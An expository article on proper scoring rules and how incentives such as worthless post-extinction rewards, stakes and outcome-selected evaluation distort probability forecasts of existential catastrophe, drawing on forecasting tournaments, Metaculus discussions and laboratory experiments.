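# Incentives and scoring rules in forecasts of existential catastrophe

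## How probability forecasts are scored, and what forecasts of catastrophe ask

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Weather services, epidemiologists and financial firms routinely issue such forecasts. Forecasting tournaments collect them from many people, on questions such as who will win an election. The organisers later compare the forecasts with what happened and reward the most accurate forecasters with money, a place in a ranking or a reputation. Some tournaments now include questions about the end of humanity. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and experts put it at 6%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Superforecasters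 are people selected for their outstanding records on short-term forecasting questions. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research.

A forecaster who correctly predicts extinction cannot be paid or recognized for it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the XPT, says readers wondered whether this had lowered the superforecasters' estimates. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who put the probability of extinction by then at 0.1% will score better than one who put it at 10%. If humanity dies out before then, the 10% forecast will have been more accurate, but nobody will be alive to score it.

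The same difficulty arises in ordinary business. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy once the quarter is over. The firm can't pay if it goes bankrupt, so the employee does best by answering zero, whatever the real risk. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do answer zero, but their incentive to do so can be derived from the formulas that organisers normally use to reward honest forecasts.

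### What the questions ask

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Extinction is one kind, but others leave survivors, such as a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover or a permanent worldwide tyranny. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, sketch a war in the 2030s, fought with nuclear and biological weapons, that kills at least 600 million people, about ten times the toll of the Second World War. If the survivors rebuilt, the war would not be an existential catastrophe, because the damage would not be permanent. The distinction matters for incentives because survivors can, at least in principle, settle a bet.

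To resolve a forecasting question is to settle officially whether the event happened. This requires a precise question. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has pointed out that a forecast that "a significant number" of people will do something may be impossible to judge. Turning a vague expectation into a checkable statement takes skill and effort, especially for long-range forecasts. Extinction is a fairly well-defined event, but questions about it are hard to resolve for other reasons. *Human extinction by 2100*, which jzima posted on the forecasting website Metaculus in 2017, is scheduled to resolve on January 2, 2100, more than 82 years after it opened. The community's forecast is 1%. Most adults who answered in the first year will be dead before anyone can resolve the question as "no", and if humans do go extinct, nobody will be left to resolve it as "yes".

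A question is unresolvable if nobody can know the answer in time to reward the forecaster, or if nobody can know it at all. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give examples of both in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The number of people pandemics will kill over the next century will be known too late for anyone forecasting now. The number of Americans a mask mandate would have saved from COVID-19 can't be observed, because history ran only once, with the mandate or without it. If the question is whether humanity will go extinct by 2100, the answer will come too late to reward today's forecasters if humanity survives, and nobody will be left to know it if humanity doesn't.

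Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock conclude that forecasting tournaments in their usual form are poorly suited to existential risk, because the stakes are extreme and feedback on accuracy is slow. Questions that clearly matter to the long-run danger may take decades to resolve, and it is often doubtful how much the quicker ones bear on it. Forecasters also have to distinguish between probabilities below 1%, which Karger and his colleagues think even experienced professionals should practise first.

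A forecaster's belief, q, is the probability the forecaster holds, and the report, r, is the probability the forecaster states. Incentives distort a forecast when they make r differ from q. Statisticians call reporting something other than one's belief "hedging", whether the report moves towards certainty or towards the middle. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, warn against calling q the "true probability" of the event, because it is one forecaster's belief at one time and another forecaster may hold a different one. Someone who sincerely believes 1% when the evidence supports 10%, and who reports 1%, has made an error, but incentives have not distorted the report.

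### Paying for honesty

Lehmann objects to asking people what they think and paying them all the same fee, because working out one's own belief takes effort and a forecaster would earn as much for a guess as for a week of research. To pay by results, an organiser needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns the reported probability and the actual outcome into a reward or a penalty.

A poorly designed scoring formula can lead forecasters to report something other than what they believe. Glenn Brier saw this problem in the middle of the last century while working at the United States Weather Bureau, which was trying to grade its forecasters. A forecaster often finds it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the grade than to work out the weather, and so is tempted into what Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called "hedging" or "playing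 the system". Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to say anything but what they thought.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

penalty = (1 − r)² if the event happens, r² if it does not.

The Brier score runs from 0, for a forecaster who was certain and right, to 1, for one who was certain and wrong. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score, so it runs from 0 to 2. Brier tried the original version on ten actual forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to say 30% every time, which would have scored 0.42.

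To see what the score does to incentives, take a forecaster who believes q and is choosing r. By that forecaster's own lights the event will happen with probability q, so the penalty to expect is

B(r) = q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r².

Differentiating with respect to r gives

B′(r) = −2q(1 − r) + 2(1 − q)r = 2(r − q).

The derivative is negative when r is below q and positive when r is above q, so the expected penalty is lowest only when the report r equals the belief q. Multiplying out the first expression gives B(r) = q(1 − q) + (r − q)². The first term is the penalty that even an honest forecaster must expect, because the event is uncertain. The second term is the extra expected penalty for misreporting, which equals the square of the gap between report and belief.

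A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The calculation above proves that the Brier score is strictly proper for a yes-or-no event.

The other rule in common use is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

reward = ln r if the event happens, ln(1 − r) if it does not.

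Here higher is better. The reward is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and negative for everyone else. A forecaster who believes q expects

L(r) = q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r),

and the derivative is

L′(r) = q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r) = (q − r) / [r(1 − r)].

The denominator is positive for every report strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign depends only on q − r. The expected reward rises while r is below q and falls once r is above q, so its only maximum is at r = q. If the forecaster is certain the event will not happen, q is 0 and the expected reward is ln(1 − r), which is highest at the honest report of 0. Similarly, if the forecaster is certain the event will happen, the best report is 1. The logarithmic score is therefore also strictly proper.

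The logarithmic score treats near-zero reports quite differently from the Brier score. As the reported probability r approaches 0, ln r falls without limit, so a forecaster who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen receives minus infinity, and no organiser can charge an infinite fine. In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of ways to elicit beliefs in economic experiments, Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) note that experimenters have to cap the penalty, and that the rule is then no longer strictly proper.

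### A rule that fails

The most natural-looking penalty is the plain distance between report and outcome, 1 − r if the event happens and r if it does not. Statisticians call it the absolute error or the linear score, and it rewards dishonesty. The expected penalty is

A(r) = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r = q + (1 − 2q)r,

a straight line in r. If q is below one half the line slopes upwards and the best report is 0. If q is above one half it slopes downwards and the best report is 1. At exactly one half every report does equally well. A forecaster who believes 5% faces an expected penalty of 0.095 for saying so and 0.05 for saying 0%, so honesty nearly doubles the charge.

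Jolliffe and Stephenson's condition for a proper score explains the difference. Raising a report r slightly increases the forecaster's penalty if the event doesn't happen and reduces it if the event does. Under the Brier score, the penalty rises at a rate of 2r in the first case and falls at a rate of 2(1 − r) in the second. The ratio of these rates, r/(1 − r), is the odds that the report expresses, so the forecaster keeps raising the report until those odds match the odds he believes in. The logarithmic score has rates of 1/(1 − r) and 1/r, which give the same ratio. Under absolute error, both rates are 1 at every report, so if lowering the report from 5% reduces the forecaster's expected penalty, lowering it further will keep reducing the penalty until the report reaches zero.

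A forecaster believes an event, such as the eruption of a particular volcano within the year, has a 5% chance of happening. The table shows the score the forecaster should expect from reporting each of five probabilities.

| Report | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) | Expected absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0500 | minus infinity | 0.050 |
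| 1% | 0.0491 | −0.240 | 0.059 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | −0.199 | 0.095 |
| 10% | 0.0500 | −0.215 | 0.140 |
| 20% | 0.0700 | −0.292 | 0.230 |

In the honest row, the forecaster reports 5% and receives a Brier penalty of 0.95², or 0.9025, if the volcano erupts and 0.05², or 0.0025, if it doesn't. Weighting these by 5% and 95% gives an expected penalty of 0.0475. Reporting 0% instead would remove the penalty if the volcano stays quiet but raise it to 1 if it erupts, for an expected penalty of 0.05. The dishonest report is therefore worse by only 0.0025, and the difference is even smaller for rarer events. The incentive to report honestly depends entirely on someone enforcing the penalty after an eruption, which has only a 5% chance of happening.

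### Origins and the general theory

The idea of measuring belief by offering bets is older than these formulas; Schlag and colleagues trace it to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. Brier published the quadratic score in 1950, and the statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the computer scientist John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general requirement, in 1956. The word "proper" apparently dates from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy. In 1971 Leonard Savage used such rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of a person's belief. Today the website Good Judgment Open grades its forecasters with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

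*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery 2005, published in a statistics journal in 2007) is the standard general treatment. Its main theorem can be shown on a graph for yes-or-no events. Suppose every score is a reward, with penalties counted as negative rewards, and let G(q) be the reward expected by a forecaster who believes the event has probability q and reports it honestly. For the Brier score, G(q) = −q(1 − q), a U-shaped curve that is zero at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. For any fixed report r, the expected reward is a straight line in q, because it equals q times one fixed number plus (1 − q) times another. Under a proper rule, that line touches the curve at q = r and lies on or below it everywhere else. A forecaster who believes q but reports r therefore expects at most the reward from reporting q.

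Gneiting and Raftery prove that this works in both directions. With a technical proviso about infinite scores, a rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex curve G (one that bends upwards throughout) through the formulas

reward if the event happens = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r),
reward if it does not = G(r) − rG′(r).

Substituting G(r) = −r(1 − r) into the formulas gives −(1 − r)² if the event happens and −r² if it doesn't, which is the Brier score with its sign reversed. There are infinitely many strictly convex curves, so there are infinitely many strictly proper rules. Absolute error fails the test because its straight lines cross the corresponding curve at q = r instead of just touching it.

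A strictly proper rule can also be presented as a series of purchases. In a version that Schlag and colleagues describe, a forecaster buys tickets that each pay one dollar if the event happens. The ticket price rises slowly from zero, and for every cent it rises the forecaster buys another two hundredths of a ticket. The forecaster can stop at any time. Someone who stops when the price is r dollars holds 2r tickets and has spent r² dollars. The payoff equals the Brier score for a forecast of r, turned into a reward, plus a fixed dollar if the event happens, which no report can change. A forecaster who believes the probability is 5% keeps buying until the price reaches five cents.

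An organiser can multiply a strictly proper score by any positive constant, or add a constant to it, and forecasters will still get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Other adjustments can remove this incentive. For example, meteorologists often restate a score as the improvement over a baseline, such as the long-run frequency of rain. Gneiting and Raftery point out that these "skill scores" are in general improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

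The choice among strictly proper rules still matters when forecasts are imperfect. As Waghmare and Ziegel stress, different rules can rank the same forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose that 2% of a long series of events happen, and that one forecaster says 0.01% every time while another says 10%. The first forecaster does better on the Brier score, where lower is better, averaging about 0.020 against 0.026. But the second does better on the logarithmic score, where higher is better, with an average of about −0.149 against −0.184. Under both rules, either forecaster would have scored better by believing and reporting 2%.

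### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs above are short because they leave a good deal unsaid about the forecaster and the organiser. They need five assumptions.

1. The organiser pays the score whatever happens. Certainty of payment is not required. Lehmann notes that a strictly proper rule still works if the organiser checks only some of the forecasts, since a fixed chance of payment merely multiplies every expected score by a constant. An organiser who wants beliefs about whether ten published studies would replicate can promise to repeat one of them. But the chance of payment has to be the same whether the event happens or not.

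2. A unit of reward is worth the same to the forecaster in every outcome. Call that worth the state weight of the outcome. The formulas for B(r) and L(r) weight each outcome by its probability and by nothing else, which amounts to assuming equal state weights. A farmer who forecasts a drought may not fit: a hundred dollars can mean far more to him after a failed harvest than after a good one.

3. The forecaster is neutral to risk, and so cares about the average score and not about how widely it might vary. Many people are averse to risk even over the small sums that laboratories pay. Under the Brier score, Schlag and colleagues explain, a risk-averse person shades reports away from the extremes to soften the worst case, so that a belief of 5% comes out as something higher, and experiments have found reports that fit this pattern. If the organiser does not know a forecaster's attitude to risk,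 no rule that pays definite sums of money can secure honesty. A rule that pays in lottery tickets for a single fixed prize can, in theory, because everyone who wants the prize wants the best chance of winning it.

4. The forecaster cares only about the score. Lehmann contrasts the paid respondent, who is indifferent to what anyone does with the answer, with a political adviser, who has views about policy and may shape the advice to suit them.

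5. The forecaster cannot affect the event, whether by making the forecast or in any other way. Schlag and colleagues build this into their set-up by assuming that the outcome is independent of the report.

Questions about human extinction violate the first two assumptions, because after extinction no organiser would be left to pay forecasters for their scores, and no forecaster would be left to use the money. They can also violate the other three.

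## When a reward is worth nothing after extinction

If a reward is worth more to the forecaster in one outcome than in the other, a few lines of algebra give the exact effect on the best report. Let w₁ be the state weight if the event happens and w₀ the state weight if it doesn't, and let S₁(r) and S₀(r) be the rewards that the organiser pays for a report of r in those two outcomes. A forecaster who believes q then wants to maximise

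V(r) = q w₁ S₁(r) + (1 − q) w₀ S₀(r).

Dividing V(r) by q w₁ + (1 − q) w₀ can't change which report is best, because that number is positive and doesn't depend on r. The division leaves

p S₁(r) + (1 − p) S₀(r), where p = q w₁ / [q w₁ + (1 − q) w₀].

A forecaster with equal state weights and a belief of p would maximise the same expression, and under a strictly proper rule that forecaster's best report is p. The forecaster with unequal weights and a belief of q therefore reports p as well. In terms of odds,

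r/(1 − r) = (w₁/w₀) × q/(1 − q).

The reported odds are the believed odds multiplied by the ratio of the state weights. This formula holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, including the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

A belief of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. If the reward is worth a tenth as much after the event, the best report has odds of 1 to 190, or about 0.52%. If it is worth twice as much after the event, the best report has odds of 2 to 19, or about 9.5%.

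| Weight ratio, w₁/w₀ | Best report for a belief of 1% | Best report for a belief of 5% | Best report for a belief of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.10% | 0.52% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.50% | 2.6% | 33% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 67% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 34% | 91% |

A reward is worth nothing to the forecaster after extinction, so w₁ is zero and the best report is 0% for any belief short of certainty. Under the Brier score, the only penalty that still matters to the forecaster is r² if humanity survives, and a report of 0% avoids it. The logarithmic score has the same problem, because its infinite penalty for reporting 0% applies only if extinction happens, when no one is left to be penalized.

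An organiser who knew that the weight ratio was 0.1 could restore honesty by paying ten times as much after the event, or could correct the reports by multiplying the odds by ten. Neither remedy works when the ratio is zero. A worthless reward stays worthless however much it is multiplied, and a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% submits the same report as one who believes it is 50%, so the organiser cannot work out what either believes.

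### Where unequal weights come from

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler, 1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares three ways of eliciting a probability from an expert. The expert can choose between lotteries, be paid by a scoring rule, or set a price for a promissory note that pays a fixed sum if the event happens. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to the expert, all three methods produce the expert's true belief. Usually an extra dollar is worth less to someone who is already rich, so the elicited probability also depends on whether the event would make the expert richer or poorer. Kadane and Winkler's "no-stakes condition" is that the expert has nothing else at stake in the event.

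The no-stakes condition is enough to secure honesty with lotteries, but not with scoring rules or promissory notes, because their payments themselves expose the expert to risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who is 75% sure that a project will succeed and whose client pays by a quadratic rule, the Brier score turned into money. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. A report of 50% earns 75 in either case, and a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer that certain payment.

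Kadane and Winkler found that shrinking the payments towards zero removes this distortion if the expert has no stakes in the outcome. It doesn't remove the effect of the stakes themselves. Suppose that the value of an extra dollar to a forecaster is inversely proportional to the forecaster's wealth, and that a flood would destroy half of that wealth. The weight ratio is then 2, and a forecaster who believes the probability of a flood is 5% reports 9.5%, even if only a few cents are on offer. A forecaster with the same belief who owns shares in a maker of survival shelters, and would be ten times richer after the flood, has a ratio of 0.1 and reports 0.52%.

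Paying forecasters in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, the standard remedy for risk aversion, doesn't help either. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, proves that the state-weight formula holds for every proper scoring rule that pays this way. The weight of an outcome is then how much winning the prize would benefit the forecaster in that outcome.

A forecaster can also value money differently across outcomes when her wealth is the same in each. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and who privately gives him a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She would value money far more if he were well enough to enjoy it with her. If a dollar would then be worth 81 times as much to her, she would report 90% under a quadratic rule, because her odds of 1 to 9 become 81 to 9. An employer who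 planned to renew the husband's contract if his chance of recovery was above 80% would be misled into renewing it.

The employer could not have discovered the error by offering the wife more bets on her husband's recovery, because a woman who put the probability at 90% and valued money equally in both outcomes would accept and refuse the same bets. Tsakas concludes that no payment scheme based only on the event can reveal beliefs unless the organiser already knows, or assumes, how the weights compare.

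The same paper's solution is to ask about something in which the wife has no stake. Suppose she learns that her husband has entered a drug trial, with an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo, and she thinks he has a 40% chance of recovery with the drug and 10% without it. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he took, so an ordinary scoring rule can elicit how likely she thinks it is that he took the placebo in each case. She will answer 20% if he recovers and 60% if he doesn't. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these answers must average to the known 50%, so she must think his overall chance of recovery is 25%. Her 20% answer means that a fifth of that 25%, or 5%, is the chance that he takes the placebo and recovers. Dividing this by the 50% chance of the placebo gives her original 10% estimate of his chance of recovery without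 the drug.

The calculation requires both answers, so the rewards must matter to her in both outcomes. If money were worthless to her while her husband was paralysed, the organiser could rely only on the 20%, which is equally consistent with a 20% chance of recovery on the placebo and 80% on the drug. An organiser who asks about extinction has the same problem, because no reward can motivate an honest answer that applies only if humanity has died out.

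### When a small chance of payment does harm

Lehmann sorts the problems in which an organiser cannot check an answer immediately into four classes. In one, only the respondent can ever observe the truth, as with side effects in a drug trial. In another, the truth will come out later, as with next quarter's sales. A third consists of past events that the respondent witnessed and the organiser did not. The last consists of events that would make the reward meaningless (w₁ = 0). Lehmann's examples include the bankruptcy of the respondent's employer and a pandemic that causes a major catastrophe.

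Lehmann puts long-term forecasts in general with the drug trial, because the people involved may not live to see the answer. They differ from forecasts of catastrophe in how the reward disappears. Let c₁ be the chance that the organiser scores and pays the forecaster if the event happens, and c₀ the chance if it doesn't. The weight ratio in the formula becomes

(c₁w₁)/(c₀w₀).

If c₁ and c₀ are equal, they cancel, however small they are, so an organiser can safely pay on only a few forecasts drawn at random. But if the chance of payment depends on the outcome, a forecaster's best report differs from what they believe. Suppose a forecasting website has a 90% chance of being able to pay after a peaceful year and a 9% chance after a nuclear war. Payment is likely overall, but c₁/c₀ is 0.1, and a forecaster who believes that war has a 5% chance does best to report 0.52%.

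### Catastrophes that leave survivors

If some people survive, the weight ratio can be above or below 1. Survivors may be poor and value a small prize highly, or they may have nothing to spend it on or no organiser left to collect it from. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a series of Metaculus questions that distinguishes a catastrophe, which kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, from a near-extinction, which meets that threshold and also cuts the population by at least 95% within 25 years.

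Suppose a forecaster has a 90% chance of surviving a catastrophe that only just meets the definition, the organiser would still pay in two thirds of cases, and money would be worth three times as much as before. Assume that without a catastrophe the forecaster would certainly survive and be paid. The weight ratio is then 0.9 × 2/3 × 3 = 1.8, and a forecaster who believes the risk is 5% would report about 8.7%. For a near-extinction, the chance of survival falls to about 5%. If the other two numbers stay the same, the ratio is 0.1, and the forecaster would report a 5% belief as 0.52%. The same person would overstate one risk and understate the other, despite believing them equally likely. These inputs are invented, and laboratory tests of stakes are needed to find out whether people respond to such ratios at all.

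Existential catastrophes that leave survivors are harder to classify. A permanent collapse of civilisation would probably destroy the currency, the forecasting website and its records, so the ratio would be close to zero even though people were still alive. A permanent worldwide tyranny might leave banks working but make it dangerous to claim a prize for predicting it.

Metaculus forecasts are much higher for disasters with survivors than for extinction, as they should be whatever the incentives, since most disasters would leave many people alive. In October 2025, Metaculus showed a 33% chance that the human population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 1% chance on jzima's question about extinction. The breakdown by cause is more informative. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* lists forecasts from September 2023 of 2.86% for catastrophe and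 0.06% for near-extinction from nuclear war, and 6.16% and 3.39% for the same outcomes from artificial intelligence. Near-extinction thus made up about a fiftieth of the risk from nuclear war and more than half of the risk from AI. Points are worthless to a dead forecaster whatever the cause of death, so incentives should lower both near-extinction forecasts by roughly the same factor. They can't explain most of the difference between the two causes, but they could have lowered both forecasts.

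### The forecaster's dilemma

The opposite distortion arises when people look at forecasts only after a disaster. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point to the economists who became famous for predicting the financial crisis of 2007–08, and to the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each for involuntary manslaughter, after a trial over their failure to warn the public. The scientists were finally acquitted in 2015, but the official's sentence, by then reduced to two years, stood.

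If people examine only the forecasts that preceded a disaster, the forecaster who always predicts disaster will have the best record. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma and demonstrate it with a simulation. They drew 10,000 numbers from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part of each number and forecast that. An "extremist" always added 2.5 to that forecast. Over all the draws, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Over the highest 5% of draws, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. This reversal occurs only when events are hard to predict. When most of each number was predictable, the perfect forecaster did better even on the extreme draws.

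Lerch and colleagues also restate a general result that includes the state-weight formula as its yes-or-no case. If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the forecaster does best to multiply each outcome's believed probability by its weight and rescale the products to add up to 1. This holds whether an outcome's weight reflects how much the forecaster values the reward or how much attention the evaluator gives it. If the evaluator looks only after disasters, w₀ is zero and the best report is 100%. If a newspaper reviews forecasts after every disaster but after only one quiet year in ten, the weight ratio is 10, and a forecaster who believes the probability is 5% does best to report 34%.

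Evaluators can avoid the dilemma by selecting forecasts by what they stated instead of what happened afterwards. For instance, they can collect every occasion on which a forecaster said 5% and count how many of the events happened. They can also use scores that emphasise extremes without selecting by outcome. For river levels, such a score could take the forecast probability of exceeding each of a range of dangerous heights and apply the Brier formula to it every day, whether or not the river rose. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, scores of this type put the perfect forecaster back ahead of the extremist. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) extends the remedy to single-number forecasts.

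Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, give a related method for events that have not happened by the time of the evaluation. They consider forecasts of when a river will flood, made for the next seven days, and show how to score them properly on those seven days alone, even if no flood comes. Across many forecasts, their evaluator sees weeks with floods as well as weeks without. People who evaluate forecasts of human extinction will only ever see periods without one, because they have to be alive to do the evaluation. This selection by outcome is the forecaster's dilemma in reverse, and it makes the forecaster who always predicted survival look best.

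### The argument over points on Metaculus

Metaculus awards points for accuracy. One commenter, who called the remark "pseudo humorous", wrote that the best strategy on a question about extinction by 2100 was to enter the lowest possible probability, since it would earn the most points if humanity survived and nobody would care about the result otherwise. A user called Linch quoted this in the discussion under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* and warned readers against deferring to Metaculus on such questions, because Linch thought at least some forecasters took the idea seriously or were flippant about accuracy for other reasons. The post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* lists further reasons Linch gave for suspicion, including very poor feedback and people's difficulty in judging such risks.

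A reply to Linch argued that the supposed strategy is hardly worth following, because by 2100 the forecaster will almost certainly be dead, Metaculus will have closed, or the points will have lost their appeal. Even a slight concern for accuracy should therefore outweigh the points. A rough estimate in the discussion assumed a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists in 2100, a 1% chance that the user is alive and a 15% chance that such a user still cares, so the chance of all three is about one in 10,000. One participant thought the chance of being alive was somewhat higher.

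The reply doesn't refute the formula. Someone who cares about nothing except points should still report zero, because a one-in-10,000 chance of enjoying them if humanity survives is better than no chance at all. But the reply does show how little honesty it takes to change the answer. Suppose that misreporting costs a forecaster k(r − q)² today, in discomfort or lost reputation, and that the Brier penalty in 2100 counts for a fraction ε of its face value if humanity survives and for nothing if it doesn't. The total expected cost is k(r − q)² + ε(1 − q)r², which is lowest at

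r = q / [1 + (ε/k)(1 − q)].

If ε is 0.0001 and k is 1, a forecaster who believes 5% reports 4.9995%. If the points matter as much as honesty, so that ε equals k, the report is 2.6%, and if they matter ten times as much, it is 0.48%. The report therefore depends on how strong the forecaster's present motives are relative to the value of a distant score, even without any discounting for late payment. Habit could have the same effect as honesty for people who forecast hundreds of ordinary questions and don't stop to treat this one differently.

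The reply's author conceded that the strategy may have some effect on shorter-term forecasts, where forecasters can expect to live to enjoy their points, but was unsure whether to discuss it publicly. A warning might help readers interpret the forecasts, but it might also give forecasters the idea, or weaken the norm of honest prediction by convincing them that others were already using the strategy. Readers of the XPT's results later had a similar dispute about its superforecasters.

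Metaculus's forecasts don't settle whether its users report strategically. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* adds up the site's forecasts of a fall of more than 95% in the human population by 2100. The total was 12.16% by the ordinary community forecast and 3.66% by a version that gives more weight to users with better records. The gap could come from strategic reporting, if the users with the best records also care most about points, or from an honest difference of opinion, if good short-term forecasters think that extinction is less likely.

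## Experiments on personal stakes and reported probabilities

Three kinds of stake might affect a forecaster's report. The first is the size of the reward for accuracy. The second is money the forecaster would gain or lose if the event happened, whatever the forecast said, such as the cost of repairing a flooded house. The third is a wish for the event to happen or not to happen. People who forecast human extinction usually have little to gain from an accurate forecast, everything to lose from the event, and a strong wish for it not to happen. Laboratory experiments can vary the first two kinds of stake separately. Experimenters often use dice or urns so that they can compare each report with a known probability.

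### The size of the reward

*Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010; journal version 2013) tested the first two kinds of stake on 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso. Each student considered 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event, the student chose one of 149 rows in a table, each listing a payment if the event happened and another if it didn't. The payments followed the Brier score, so each row corresponded to a reported probability. Row 30, for example, stood for a report of 20% and paid 1,440 CFA francs if the event happened and 3,840 if it didn't. At the end, one event was drawn at random to determine everyone's earnings.

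The control group could earn up to 4,000 francs, or about nine dollars. Another group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a month's starting salary for a graduate. A further group considered the larger payments only hypothetically, and everyone in it received 3,000 francs regardless of their answers. The table shows typical reports in each group, calculated from the curves that Armantier and Treich fitted to the answers about the simplest events.

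| Reward | Report for a 3% event | Report for a 90% event |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4,000 francs | 10% | 84% |
| Up to 40,000 francs | 33% | 67% |
| Flat fee of 3,000 francs | 5% | 88% |

In this experiment, larger payments made the reported probabilities less accurate. Risk aversion can explain this, because overstating the probability of an unlikely event works like insurance. Armantier and Treich show that larger payments could in theory make people either more or less cautious, since they widen the gap between good and bad outcomes but also make everyone richer. Here, people became more cautious.

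The flat fee produced the least biased reports but also the noisiest. The unexplained variation in reports had a standard deviation of 13.3 percentage points, against 10.7 in the control group, and students more often ranked events in the wrong order.

The way an event was described also affected the reports. When students had to calculate the chance that two dice would add up to certain totals, the control group's typical report for a 3% event was about 22% instead of 10%. Some of that difference may come from honest arithmetic errors, which would change students' beliefs and not just their reports.

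### Gains and losses that depend on the event

Two more groups received the control group's payments plus a bonus of either 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. A risk-averse person values an extra franc less after receiving a bonus, so the state-weight formula predicts lower reports. For a 90% event, the typical report was 84% in the control group, 79% with the smaller bonus, and 74% with the larger one, which nearly halved the reported odds compared with the control group.

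The bonuses had no clear effect on reports of rare events. At a probability of 3%, Armantier and Treich found no significant difference from the control group, and at 5% they found a significant difference in only one of three sets of events. According to their theory, the larger bonus should have pushed reports below the true probability for every event, but students still overstated the probabilities of unlikely events. Each group had only 41 to 44 members, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

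Some forecasters can also choose their stake by betting on the event. Suppose that each franc bet earns a profit of k francs if the event happens and is lost otherwise. The forecaster keeps adding to the bet until another franc would bring no expected benefit, which is when

q w₁k = (1 − q)w₀.

Rearranging gives (w₁/w₀) × q/(1 − q) = 1/k. The left-hand side is the formula for the odds of the best report, so the report is

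r = 1/(1 + k).

The forecaster reports the break-even probability of the bet, whatever they believe about the event. Their belief determines how much they bet. This holds for any forecaster who bets some of the available money but not all of it. By the same reasoning, a risk-averse forecaster who could trade on the event in a prediction market would report the market's price.

Armantier and Treich tested this by letting two more groups of students bet up to 2,000 francs at odds that doubled or quadrupled a winning bet. The theory predicted that these groups would report 50% and 25%, respectively, across a range of probabilities. Reports moved in the predicted direction for likely events, but they were less uniform than predicted. For a 90% event, they fell to about 78% and 73%. Students bet heavily on that event and used their lower forecasts as partial insurance against losing their bets.

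### Whether people notice the opportunity

Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, investigated whether people notice when they can hedge against a loss by adjusting the beliefs they report. Their experiments in London and Copenhagen had 282 participants. In one game, a player could take a safe payment or trust a partner, who could then return the favour or take advantage. Players also guessed how many of the nine other people in the room would return the favour. A player who trusted could reduce the loss from betrayal by guessing low, because a low guess would earn more if betrayal was common.

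Blanco and colleagues paid 30 people for both tasks and another 30 for one task chosen at random. Random selection prevents hedging, because good earnings in one task can't make up for poor earnings in the other. The two groups behaved almost identically. Sixteen people in the first group trusted their partner, compared with 17 in the second, and the average guesses of those who trusted were 6.13 and 6.18 out of nine. No participant mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterwards.

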